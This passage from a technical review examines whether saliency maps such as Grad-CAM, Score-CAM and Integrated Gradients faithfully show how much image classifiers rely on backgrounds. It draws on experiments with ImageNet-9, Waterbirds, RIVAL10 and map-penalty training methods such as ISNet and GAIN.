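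The researchers consider local control lost when withdrawability stays at or below 0.20 for three consecutive tested layers, and locality lost when it stays at or below half its initial value for two consecutive layers. They tested 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the table, a depth of 0 is the first tested point and 1 is the last. The UrbanCars images pair a car with a background and an accompanying object, and the researchers replaced each of these separately.

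| Images | Network | Locality falls first | Control eventually lost | Median depth at which control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 83.8% | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-9 | ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 87.1% | 0.63 |

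The ImageNet-9 rows, from the paper's appendix, compare Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand. The pattern is slightly weaker in these rows, and local control lasts slightly deeper into the network. A depth of 0.67 in the ResNet-50 is around the twelfth of the 17 tested points, so local control ends several blocks before the last layer, where Grad-CAM usually takes its map.

The order of the two changes is less informative than it looks. Locality only has to fall by half, while withdrawability has to fall to 0.20, so if the two declined together, locality would usually cross its threshold first. The loss of control is the stronger result, at least for the ResNet-50. In a standard ViT, control must be lost somewhere, because the answer comes from a separate class token that the researchers never replace, and changing the image patches after the last block can't affect it. The finding for the ViT is that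 control is usually lost several blocks earlier.

The percentages also cover only pairs in which removing the background cue lowered the score by at least 0.5. This excludes backgrounds that made no difference and those that counted against the predicted class.

Three checks support the finding that control is lost. When the researchers widened the replaced region by up to four rings of locations, control lasted longer but usually still disappeared. When they compared two ways of choosing the replacement background, the depths at which control was lost had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 2,312 pairs. Replacing random regions of the same size didn't reproduce the pattern, but this check omits images whose background covers more than half the image, because no equally large region fits outside it.

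The study also tested whether the result could help reduce background reliance, using a trained module that rewrites the background states at a layer chosen for each image, preferably before control is lost. On ImageNet-9, this reduced the ResNet-50's background gap from 14.1 to 7.7 points, compared with 9.6 points for rewriting at one fixed layer. The ViT's gap fell from 13.1 to 7.0 points. However, the unmodified ResNet-50 scored only 76.2% on Original, far below the 96.2% that Xiao and colleagues measured for theirs, and the paper does not explain the difference.

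### Leakage between parts of an object

Two other studies from 2026 found the same kind of mixing between parts of one object. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to predict attributes such as beak colour from a pretrained transformer's features for one part of a bird. Features from the wing predicted the head's attributes almost as accurately as features from the head did.

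Natural correlations between parts could explain some of this leakage, since species with a certain beak colour may also have a certain wing colour. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared the results with a design that separates the parts before the final network processes them, so that the wing's features come only from the wing. Leakage was substantially smaller in that design, so natural correlations can't account for all of it.

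Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much classifiers depend on such leakage. They studied transformers that explain a decision by listing the evidence from each part of the object. When the researchers painted over a part with the image's mean colour, that part kept 75 to 95% of its original evidence in existing classifiers, but 3% in a classifier they built to process each part separately.

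They also made the existing classifiers process each part of the image separately. Accuracy on a set of bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 points, depending on the classifier. Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar input, since these networks had always processed parts together. Retraining the last blocks under the new conditions recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

Tomczyk and colleagues then tested whether the evidence credited to each part predicted the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for their own classifier and at most 0.34 for the others. An explanation can therefore highlight a specific region without reliably indicating what that region contributes.

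Neither study measured leakage from backgrounds, and Tomczyk and colleagues cropped their images to the object. But attention works the same way between an object and its background as it does between two parts of an object, such as an insect's wing and head.

### Background evidence that appears on the object

A saliency map taken from a late layer shows where information is at that layer, which may not be where it came from in the image. The map may therefore show background evidence on the object. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the mixing of information across locations with the background share of a saliency map.

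For a ResNet-50, the inference follows from how the network computes its class scores. After the last block, the network averages each feature map over its cells and adds up the averages with fixed weights. The class score is therefore a sum of one contribution per cell, plus a constant. These contributions are the Grad-CAM scores before the method sets negative values to zero.

Replacing the background cells at this layer changes the class score by exactly the change in their contributions. If withdrawability is still at or below 0.20 there, at least 80% of the swap effect comes from the cells over the object. *Inference Dynamics* counts a cell as background if the background covers at least a quarter of it, so ambiguous cells at the object's edge don't explain this. The weak point is that the paper's definition requires control to stay low for only three consecutive layers, not through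 the last layer.

The effect on the background share could be large. Network A from the first table has object evidence of 3 and background evidence of 1, so its true background share is 25%. If 80% of the background evidence moves to object locations, a map from the last layer would show a share of 5%.

Mixing can also raise the share, because object evidence spreads to background locations. If a third of network A's object evidence moves this way as well, the share becomes 30%. A late-layer map can therefore give a share that is too high or too low, and the size of the error may differ between networks that mix information differently.

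Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient trace the calculation back to the pixels, so mixing doesn't shift their attributions in this way. Their maps can differ from Grad-CAM's for the same image even when both are calculated correctly. Mixing could also help explain why the networks in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* had strongly concentrated class-activation maps despite relying heavily on backgrounds.

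## What happens to the background share when the background is replaced

If the background share measures how much a network relies on the background, it should change when, for example, a leaf that supports the label "insect" is replaced with a road that doesn't. Adhikari and colleagues tested this in 2024 by computing the share on several ImageNet-9 variants. The share hardly changed among correctly classified images, even though the same background changes lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published a reply since. The closest later work is the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, which used different images and five different attribution methods.

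### Five networks and their background gaps

Adhikari and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on IN-9L, along with a ResNet-101, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer (ViT). They made saliency maps for the class each network predicted, using Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and FullGrad. They kept the 3,602 test images (89% of the total) in which the background covers more than 30% of the picture, and averaged the background share over each of five variants.

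The table gives their accuracies as percentages. The last column is the background gap that follows from them.

| Network | Original | Only-FG | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 (IN-9L) | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 5.3 |
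| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 9.4 |
| ViT | 96.5 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 5.6 |

One point is about 36 images, so the three smallest gaps differ by at most 18 images and are effectively equal.

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored more than 7 points higher on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand than the one Xiao and colleagues tested in 2020. The newer network was probably trained differently, as Adhikari and colleagues took its weights from timm, a public library of pretrained networks. Leaving out images with little background probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because the IN-9L network took the same test and scored within a point of the 2020 figures. The gap between the newer ImageNet network's Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand scores is almost the same as in 2020 (5.8 points against 6.0), so the network is more accurate on cut-and-pasted images but depends about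 as much on the background's class.

The study also degraded the original backgrounds with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation. This lowered the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points on average, compared with 10.0 for the four variants with a replaced background. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that changing the context matters more than perturbing it. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of the new scene, because replacing a background also involves cutting out the object, and Mixed-Same alone lowered this network's accuracy by 6.3 points.

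### A steady share among correct predictions

Adhikari and colleagues separated the images that the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified correctly from those it misclassified. For the correctly classified images, the background share was about the same on Original and all three composites. They take this as a sign that attribution methods struggle to tell relevant backgrounds from irrelevant ones.

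Whether a steady share is a fault depends on how the method treats negative scores. Suppose the object contributes 3 points to the score of the right class, a matching background adds 1, and a mismatched one subtracts 1. A perfect map that discards negative scores would give the matching background a share of 25% and the mismatched one 0%. A perfect map that uses absolute values would give both 25%. A steady share is therefore expected from FullGrad, which uses absolute values, but surprising from Grad-CAM, which is supposed to drop evidence against the class.

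The selection of images also makes the background share more likely to look steady. This ResNet-50 correctly classifies a net 5.8% fewer of the 3,602 images on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, or about 209 images. Those images drop out of the correct group, and they are the ones for which the background mattered most. The paper's wording could also mean that the group contains only objects the network recognised in every variant. In that case, the study looked for a change in the share only among objects for which changing the background never made the answer wrong.

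The average background share can stay the same while individual shares change. If one insect's share rises from 30% to 50% on a new background and another's falls from 50% to 30%, the average is 40% both times. ImageNet-9 shows the same object in each composite, so researchers could subtract the two shares for each object to measure the change.

### Higher shares among wrong predictions

Misclassified ImageNet-9 images had background shares "approximately 20%" higher than correctly classified ones. For the degraded backgrounds, the difference was about 10%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. A relative increase of 20% would raise a 35% share to 42%, while an increase of 20 percentage points would raise it to 55%.

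Adhikari and colleagues report a strong link between attention to context and misclassification. However, their maps explain the predicted class, and when an image is misclassified, the background may support that wrong class. Suppose an insect adds 2 points to the "insect" score and 1 to the "vehicle" score, while the road behind it adds 0 and 3. The model then predicts "vehicle", and a perfect map for that class puts 75% of its score on the road, while a perfect map for "insect" puts none there.

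So the higher share may show the maps working correctly, since they highlight the background when it supports the mistake. But it doesn't show that a high share identifies images whose correct answer depends on the background, because the maps explain the true class for correctly classified images and a wrong class for the others. A fairer comparison would use maps for the true class on every image.

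A badly cut object can raise the share as well, because an unchanged background then makes up a larger part of the evidence.

Mixed-Next could help separate these explanations, because the class of every background is known. If the maps detect errors caused by the background, the share should be higher when the network predicts the background's class than when it predicts another wrong class. Adhikari and colleagues put all errors in one group.

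### Black and noise backgrounds

On Only-FG images, where everything around the object is black, the background share exceeded 30%. When Adhikari and colleagues instead filled the background with Gaussian noise, white noise or mean values, the share stayed at around 30%. They saw the effect in both convolutional networks and transformers. They had expected a share near zero because they consider these backgrounds free of information. They conclude that attribution methods assign importance to irrelevant pixels, and they compare the fills to suppressor variables.

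Black and random-noise backgrounds aren't comparable to suppressors. A black background is the same in every image, and random noise is unrelated to the object, so neither can help the network cancel noise in the object's pixels.

A better explanation is that the fill itself can change the output. The ViT and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on Mixed-Same and on Mixed-Rand, yet the ViT scores 3.2 points lower on Only-FG. The objects are the same, so the two networks must differ in how they respond to the black fill.

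*ContextShift* (2026) found similar effects in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Plain colours reduced accuracy modestly, smooth gradients somewhat more, and low-frequency noise, which forms broad blotches, the most. Accuracy fell mainly because the detectors missed more objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, classifiers had similar accuracy on black, white and noise backgrounds, but these fills could all reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

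This reply justifies some attribution to black pixels, but not any particular amount. Part of the 30% may come from enlarging coarse maps. As calculated earlier, enlarging a perfect 7-by-7 map of an object 64 pixels wide puts 23% of the score on the background. For an object 128 pixels wide, which covers about a third of the image, the figure is 12%. Enlargement would have this effect with any fill, which might be why black and noise gave such similar shares.

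Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that real misattribution also exists. They permanently set some weights of a VGG-type network to zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. They made one set by joining strips of real photographs and the other with an image generator.

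| Method | Hidden part's score, joined photographs | Hidden part's score, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are the square root of the summed squared scores in the hidden part, divided by the same quantity for the whole map, which is different from a background share. A uniform map would reach 49%, but any value above zero is an error here because the hidden pixels cannot influence the prediction.

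Grad-CAM makes this error because it applies the same weight to every location in a feature map. If a feature is active in the hidden part, Grad-CAM credits it there even though the later layers don't use that location. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which is zero in the hidden part. But it left 61% of the image blank when only 24% was hidden.

The same error can't explain a high Grad-CAM share in the last layer of a ResNet-50, where every cell of a feature map has the same weight. Score-CAM has a different problem, because it uses a softmax to convert each feature map's score into a weight, which makes every weight positive. A feature map whose score is 2 points below another's still gets about 14% of the other's weight, even if it responds to something that counts against the class. Score-CAM can therefore add background features to the map that a signed method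 would subtract.

Integrated Gradients, which was not among the five methods, can produce the opposite result. As explained earlier, its background share on Only-FG is exactly zero with a black baseline, however strongly the black pixels affect the network. For example, suppose an invented linear network outputs twice the object's brightness minus half the background's, and the image has an object brightness of 0.6 and a black background. With a black baseline, the object gets 1.2 and the background 0. With a white baseline, where every brightness is 1, the object in the same image and network gets −0.8 and the background 0.5, so the background share in absolute values is 38%.

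*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a baseline of zeros, but zero doesn't always mean black. Programs for ImageNet classifiers often subtract the average colour from each image first, so zero stands for that average. Integrated Gradients then gives no score to a background of the average colour but can give one to a black background.

The encoding of brightness also matters in experiments. Clark and colleagues repeated their watermark study with inverted colour values, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about equally well. Adding the bright watermark had raised the relative score of the watermarked area in Integrated Gradients maps under the standard encoding. With inverted values, it lowered the score in two of the three training conditions and made no visible difference in the third.

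Neither a background share of zero nor one of 30% is enough to tell whether a saliency map is good when the background is black. One could test how much the black background matters by replacing it with other fills, measuring how much the network's scores change, and comparing that change with the background share for each object.

### Large and small objects

Adhikari and colleagues had expected a larger background share for small objects, which have more background around them. They found similar shares for large and small objects, which means that the maps concentrated much more strongly on the small ones. If each background pixel had kept the same score relative to an object pixel, a share of 40% in an image that is 60% background would have risen to 72% in one that is 85% background.

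The two groups also contain different photographs, and small objects may belong to different classes or appear in different kinds of scene. Nauen and colleagues' system can paste the same object at several sizes, which would remove this difference. They used it to measure how accuracy changes with size, but it could also provide images for saliency maps. Computing the background gap separately for each size would test whether networks depend more on the background when objects are small.

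### The two ResNet-50s

With Score-CAM, the average background share was above 60% for the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L and below 40% for the one trained on ImageNet. Their background gaps are 14.5 and 5.8 points respectively, so the network with the larger share also has the larger gap, as expected under the common reading. The comparison is fair in that both networks have the same architecture and processed the same images.

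But two networks are too few to establish a correlation. If the shares were unrelated to the gaps, they would still rank two networks correctly half the time. These two also choose among different classes, nine broad ones for the IN-9L network and 1,000 narrow ones for the ImageNet network. The ImageNet network's maps may therefore highlight details that distinguish one kind of beetle from another, which would lower its background share even if both networks relied equally on the leaves.

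The IN-9L network's background share was above 60% on every variant, including Only-FG, where it can't reflect the use of leaves or roads because the images contain none. A uniform map would also give a share of 60% if the background covered 60% of the image, so these maps may barely distinguish the object from its surroundings.

Adhikari and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the amount of training data. But the amount of data hardly affected the gap in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, though they only varied the number of images from the nine classes. The EfficientNet result in the 2024 study doesn't support this explanation either. That network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet, but its gap of 9.4 points is well above the ResNet-50's 5.8.

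## Do models with more attribution on the background lose more accuracy?

Some models with more attribution on the background do lose more accuracy, but the relationship is too weak to rank models by their maps. Training a network on random backgrounds removed its background gap, and its maps seemed to shift towards the object. In a study of 17 networks, however, the ones most sensitive to background changes had maps that matched the object well. Training networks to keep attribution off the background also gives mixed results, because a network can learn to produce such maps while still using the background.

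### A network with almost no background gap

Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand. The table compares its accuracy with that of a ResNet-50 trained on Original, in percent.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | −0.2 |

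A gap of −0.2 points is about eight images out of 4,050, so this network's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the background fits the object. But the network lost 12.7 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some of that loss comes from no longer having the help of real backgrounds, but the network had also been trained only on cut-out objects.

These two networks would be a good first test of any attribution method because they have the same architecture but their gaps differ by 20 points. A method that gave both the same average background share over the test set would clearly fail. Xiao and colleagues published maps for only two photographs.

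Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because two networks are too few to establish a link between background attribution and accuracy loss. The same limitation applies to the two ResNet-50s compared by Score-CAM. The Mixed-Rand network was also trained on images with a cut edge around every object. If it learned to use those edges, its maps could highlight the object's outline for a reason unrelated to background reliance.

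### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared saliency maps with behaviour in many more networks. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid workers to draw object masks by hand. They trained only a new final layer on each pretrained network to choose among the ten classes. All the networks then reached at least 90% accuracy, which limits the influence of differences in overall ability.

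Instead of swapping backgrounds, the researchers added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and with ten random draws for each. If a_obj is the accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg the accuracy with a noisy background, and ā the average of the two, their measure is

$$\text{relative foreground sensitivity} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

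Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects, a difference of 20 points. For the same average of 70%, the largest possible difference is 60 points (100% and 40%), so the relative foreground sensitivity is 20/60, or 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that only noise on the object lowers accuracy, and a negative value would mean that noise on the background lowers it more than noise on the object does.

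The lowest values came from ResNets trained adversarially, meaning on images with tiny changes chosen to fool them. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked background reliance to being easily fooled by such changes. These ResNets and SimCLR, a network pretrained without labels, also lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with grey. Without that result, the low values could have meant that the ResNets cope unusually well with noise on the object. Xiao and colleagues had also found that adversarial training didn't reduce the background gap.

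Moayeri and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM and used several measures of how well they matched the object masks. One is the share of a map's total score that falls on the object, which is 1 minus the background share. The networks differed much less in their maps than in their sensitivity to noise, and the two measures ranked them differently.

| Networks | Relative foreground sensitivity | Match between map and object |
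|---|---|---|
| ResNets with adversarial training | Lowest of all | High |
| DeiT (transformers trained only on ImageNet) | Much lower than ViT | High |
| ViT (transformers trained on more data) | High | Generally lower |
| CLIP transformers (trained on images with captions) | Reduced | Consistently low |

Only the CLIP transformers fit the common reading that models with more attribution on the background lose more accuracy. DeiT and ViT show the opposite, with maps that match the object better in the networks that are more sensitive to the background.

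Grad-CAM's grid size and transformers' patchier maps can each distort comparisons between a ResNet and a transformer. But these distortions don't explain the results for the adversarially trained ResNets, which have the same architectures as the standard ones.

However, adding noise to the background is closer to making it black than to swapping it, as Mixed-Rand does, because noise makes the original background harder to recognise without suggesting another class. The study shows that a saliency map can misrepresent how sensitive a network is to the background, but a ranking by background gap could have been different.

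The maps were better at separating classes. Ships and birds had low relative foreground sensitivity in most networks, and their maps also assigned more of the score to the background, particularly to water and branches. Object size may explain part of this agreement. Ships and birds seem to be smaller than other objects in these photographs, which by itself tends to raise the background share. Noise on a small object also changes fewer pixels. When the researchers equalised the total noise in the two regions, the differences between classes shrank slightly.

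### Comparisons across many models

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, came closer to testing this directly on ImageNet-9. They trained several ResNet-50 networks with different methods for reducing background reliance, then plotted each network's accuracy against how well its saliency maps separated object pixels from background pixels.

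Map quality and accuracy were positively correlated only on Mixed-Next, where every background suggests a wrong class. There, map quality accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.4, a correlation of about 0.63). Some networks had well-centred maps but low accuracy.

This moderately supports the common reading, because reliance on backgrounds does the most harm on Mixed-Next. But accuracy also depends on how well a network recognises objects. Suppose one network scores 80% on Mixed-Same and 70% on Mixed-Rand, and another scores 72% and 70%. The gap is 10 points for the first and 2 points for the second, but a plot of accuracy on Mixed-Rand would show them as equal.

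Overall ability can even reverse the relationship. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) reports figures for seven transformers that show this. In the table, "match" is the overlap between map and mask divided by the area they cover together, averaged over object and background. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects against varied backgrounds, at unusual angles and from unusual viewpoints. AugReg networks are vision transformers trained with stronger augmentation and regularisation.

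| Network | Match between map and object | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, base | 61.6 | 80.8 | 31.4 | 49.4 |
| DeiT, small | 60.7 | 78.1 | 28.3 | 49.8 |
| ViT, base | 58.3 | 81.5 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| AugReg, small | 57.7 | 81.4 | 34.3 | 47.1 |
| AugReg, base | 57.1 | 84.4 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| ViT, large | 54.4 | 82.9 | 37.4 | 45.5 |
| AugReg, large | 43.6 | 85.6 | 46.5 | 39.1 |

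Networks whose saliency maps match the object better tend to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation between match and accuracy drop is 0.89, whereas under the common reading of these maps it should be negative.

These results do not show that object-centred maps cause failures. The large networks lose less accuracy because they are better in general, and their maps may match the object poorly because they highlight only a few decisive parts of it. A map that marks only an insect's head has a background share of zero but matches the whole insect poorly. ObjectNet also changes more than the background. Still, anyone choosing among these seven networks by their maps would have picked one of the two least robust.

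A direct test would compute the background share and the background gap for many networks on the same ImageNet-9 images. The number needed depends on the strength of the link. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

That means about 29 networks for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for 0.3. Thirty versions of one ResNet-50 wouldn't count as independent if they differed only in their random starting weights. It would be better to use networks that differ in how much they depend on backgrounds, like the 48 models described in the next section.

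The comparison would also have to control for overall accuracy, since more accurate networks tend to have smaller gaps. Comparing networks within each architecture would prevent differences in grid size from being mistaken for differences in reliance. Using the same images for every network would control for object size. The attribution method, the class it explains and the treatment of negative scores would also have to be the same for every network.

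### Training the map onto the object

Another way to test the link is to change the map and measure how the network's behaviour changes. If the map reflects what the network uses, shifting attribution onto the object should reduce background reliance.

Chang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-9 with a penalty for saliency outside the object. They also trained on images with the object removed, where the network should no longer predict the object's class, and on images with a changed background, where the prediction should stay the same. Their best network used the penalty and both kinds of altered images, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Training on changed backgrounds should make a network rely less on the background even without the penalty.

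Chefer and colleagues changed the maps without altering any images. They started from finished transformers and trained them a little further on only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L = 0.8\,(2\,L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{obj}}) + 0.2\,L_{\text{class}}$$

L_bg grows with the map's scores on the background, and L_obj grows as the scores on the object fall below their maximum of 1. L_class keeps the classifier working by making it more confident in the class it already predicts.

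The match between map and object improved in all seven transformers, by 3 to 17 points. On average, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet and by 5.8 on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier networks had misclassified. It fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet itself. The gains were about as large when a program, rather than people, drew the object masks.

Comparing the seven networks with each other had contradicted the common reading, but each network moved in the expected direction when its maps changed. The size of the change in the map predicted the benefit poorly. The match rose by 17.4 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 5.1 points in the large AugReg network, while the match rose by 7.5 points and accuracy by 7.1 points in the base ViT.

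The researchers also left out one part of the training at a time. Without the background penalty, the base ViT still gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet, compared with 7.1 with the full training, but only 3.1 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.1. Part of the benefit therefore came from something other than suppressing the background in the map. None of these test sets changes only the background, so the gains don't show that the background gap shrank.

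### Clean maps from networks that still use the background

Planting a false clue makes the test stricter because the researchers know exactly what the network should ignore. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, added a square, triangle or circle to the background of dog photographs, using a different shape for each of three breeds. They then tested networks on photographs with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes assigned to the wrong breed.

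Their own method, ISNet, penalises background scores in maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. GAIN penalises Grad-CAM maps instead, and RRR penalises plain derivatives. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and are 1 for a perfect classifier.

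| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| GAIN (Grad-CAM penalty) | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| RRR (derivative penalty) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| ISNet (LRP penalty) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Remove the background, then classify | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

ISNet's score is the same in all three tests and about equal to that of a standard network trained without the shapes (0.56), so it learned to ignore the shapes with almost no loss in score. GAIN did barely better than standard training, even though its penalty also targeted the background.

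*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that networks trained with a Grad-CAM penalty can learn to produce "deceiving" maps, which show no attention to the background even though it still influences the decision. The paper calls this spurious mapping.

Spatial mixing in earlier layers can move all the background's evidence to the locations over the object. The last-layer Grad-CAM map then satisfies the penalty on background attribution, but replacing the background can still change the prediction. LRP avoids this problem because it traces the evidence back to the original pixels.

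The Grad-CAM penalty was more effective on photographs of faces in which Bassi and colleagues had planted shapes. Misleading shapes lowered the standard network's score from 0.97 to 0.40 and GAIN's from 0.89 to 0.63. The penalty reduced the dependence in this set of photographs but left it almost unchanged in the other, and a reader couldn't tell which had happened from the penalty's effect on the map alone.

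Tracing scores to the pixels isn't enough either. The researchers also tried the ISNet penalty with Input×Gradient maps. On faces, the shapes didn't affect the resulting network's score, but it was only about 0.50 in every test, compared with 0.81 for ISNet. According to *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, penalties on derivatives and on Input×Gradient worked well only in shallower networks.

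In the same experiments, one network had to predict both the breed and the object mask. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* reports that such networks could outline the object accurately while the background still influenced their class scores. On the dog photographs, the network's score fell from 0.52 with the familiar shapes to 0.38 with misleading ones.

If a network was trained to optimise its saliency map, a low background share in that map is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the background. A comparison across models should leave such networks out or analyse them separately. Chang and colleagues included networks trained with a saliency penalty in their comparison, which could have weakened the correlation they found.

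### Sharper attention and saliency rewards

Two methods from 2026 also produce more focused maps. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) changes how a transformer's image patches use information from each other. Ordinary attention gives every patch a positive weight, even one that matches poorly. The new version calculates a second set of weights, which are largest for the worst matches, and subtracts it from the first. It then sets negative results almost to zero and rescales the rest. Training does not penalize the map, so it does not directly reward the network for hiding background evidence.

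The share of the maps' highest-scoring parts that fell on the object was more than 25 points higher than in an ordinary transformer. The Differential Transformer, an earlier design that also subtracts one set of attention weights from another, was in between. The researchers then tested the networks on Waterbirds. The table, calculated from their results, shows the accuracy lost when a bird appears on the wrong type of background.

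| Network | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Differential Transformer | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Inhibited attention | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The common reading holds here, since the networks with more attribution on the object lose less accuracy. They also have similar architectures and the same training settings, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But attribution on the object differs by more than 25 points across the networks, while their average accuracy loss differs by only 2 points. With three networks, the maps would also give the right order by chance one time in six. The researchers also made the maps from separately trained versions with a class token, whereas the original classifiers averaged over all patches.

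In object detection, models with more attention on the background did not always lose more accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues pasted objects from COCO onto volcanoes, glaciers and other unlikely scenes. The ordinary detector's score fell from 38.2 to 37.5, while the detectors with inhibited attention and differential attention lost nothing. Yet the differential detector put the smallest share of its attention on the objects, 39% compared with 43% for the ordinary one.

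*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the saliency map as a reward in training vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. People had drawn a box around the part of each picture needed for the answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward was higher when a larger share of the answer's saliency map fell inside the box. The model was also rewarded for correctness and format.

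Training raised the share inside the box from 19.3% to 25.3% without the saliency reward and to 30.1% with it. Adding the reward also improved average accuracy on nine question-answering tests by 1.5%. The model may have become better at finding the relevant part of the picture, which would improve both the map and the answers. This doesn't establish that it stopped using the rest of the picture. Testing that would require changing the picture outside the box and checking whether the answers stay the same.

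The reward could also have the same weakness as the Grad-CAM penalty. The map assigns credit to image patches after a separate transformer has processed the image, when each patch can already contain information from other parts of it. Gong and colleagues chose this map partly because it takes little compute during training, and they acknowledge that other methods may be more faithful.

### Making the selected region the only input

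A different solution is iFAM, a two-stage transformer by Aniraj and colleagues that classifies an image using only the patches its first stage selects. Every attention layer in the second stage adds −∞ to the score of any connection that involves an unselected patch, so the softmax gives that connection a weight of exactly zero. For a given selection, the unselected patches therefore have no effect on the second stage, and no attribution method is needed to estimate their influence.

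The timing of the mask matters. With an early mask, the classifier processes only the selected patches from the start. With a late mask, it processes the whole image and discards the results at unselected locations only after information has spread between locations. Aniraj and colleagues compared the two on 200 bird species, first on ordinary photographs and then on new backgrounds. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

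| Network | Ordinary photographs | New backgrounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fully retrained, no mask | 91.6 | 68.4 | 23.2 |
| Late mask from a trained segmentation model | 90.7 | 74.8 | 15.9 |
| Early mask from a trained segmentation model | 91.4 | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| iFAM, four parts | 90.1 | 86.1 | 4.0 |

The late-mask network discards everything at background locations before it classifies, so a map of that final step would attribute almost nothing to the background, yet the network still lost 15.9 points of accuracy on new backgrounds. Applying the mask early reduced the loss to 2.6 points, which suggests that most of the late-mask network's dependence on the background came from information that spatial mixing had already carried into the object's locations. This is stronger evidence against judging reliance from late-layer maps than the Grad-CAM penalty result, because neither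 network was trained with a penalty on its map.

The region that iFAM selects can still contain background. In one experiment, the training photographs mostly showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The first stage divided its selection into eight parts, one of which consistently covered indoor scenery. Removing that part raised accuracy on the harder group, dogs indoors, from 78.8% to 81.7%. Then dropping patches that fitted their part poorly raised it to 83.0%.

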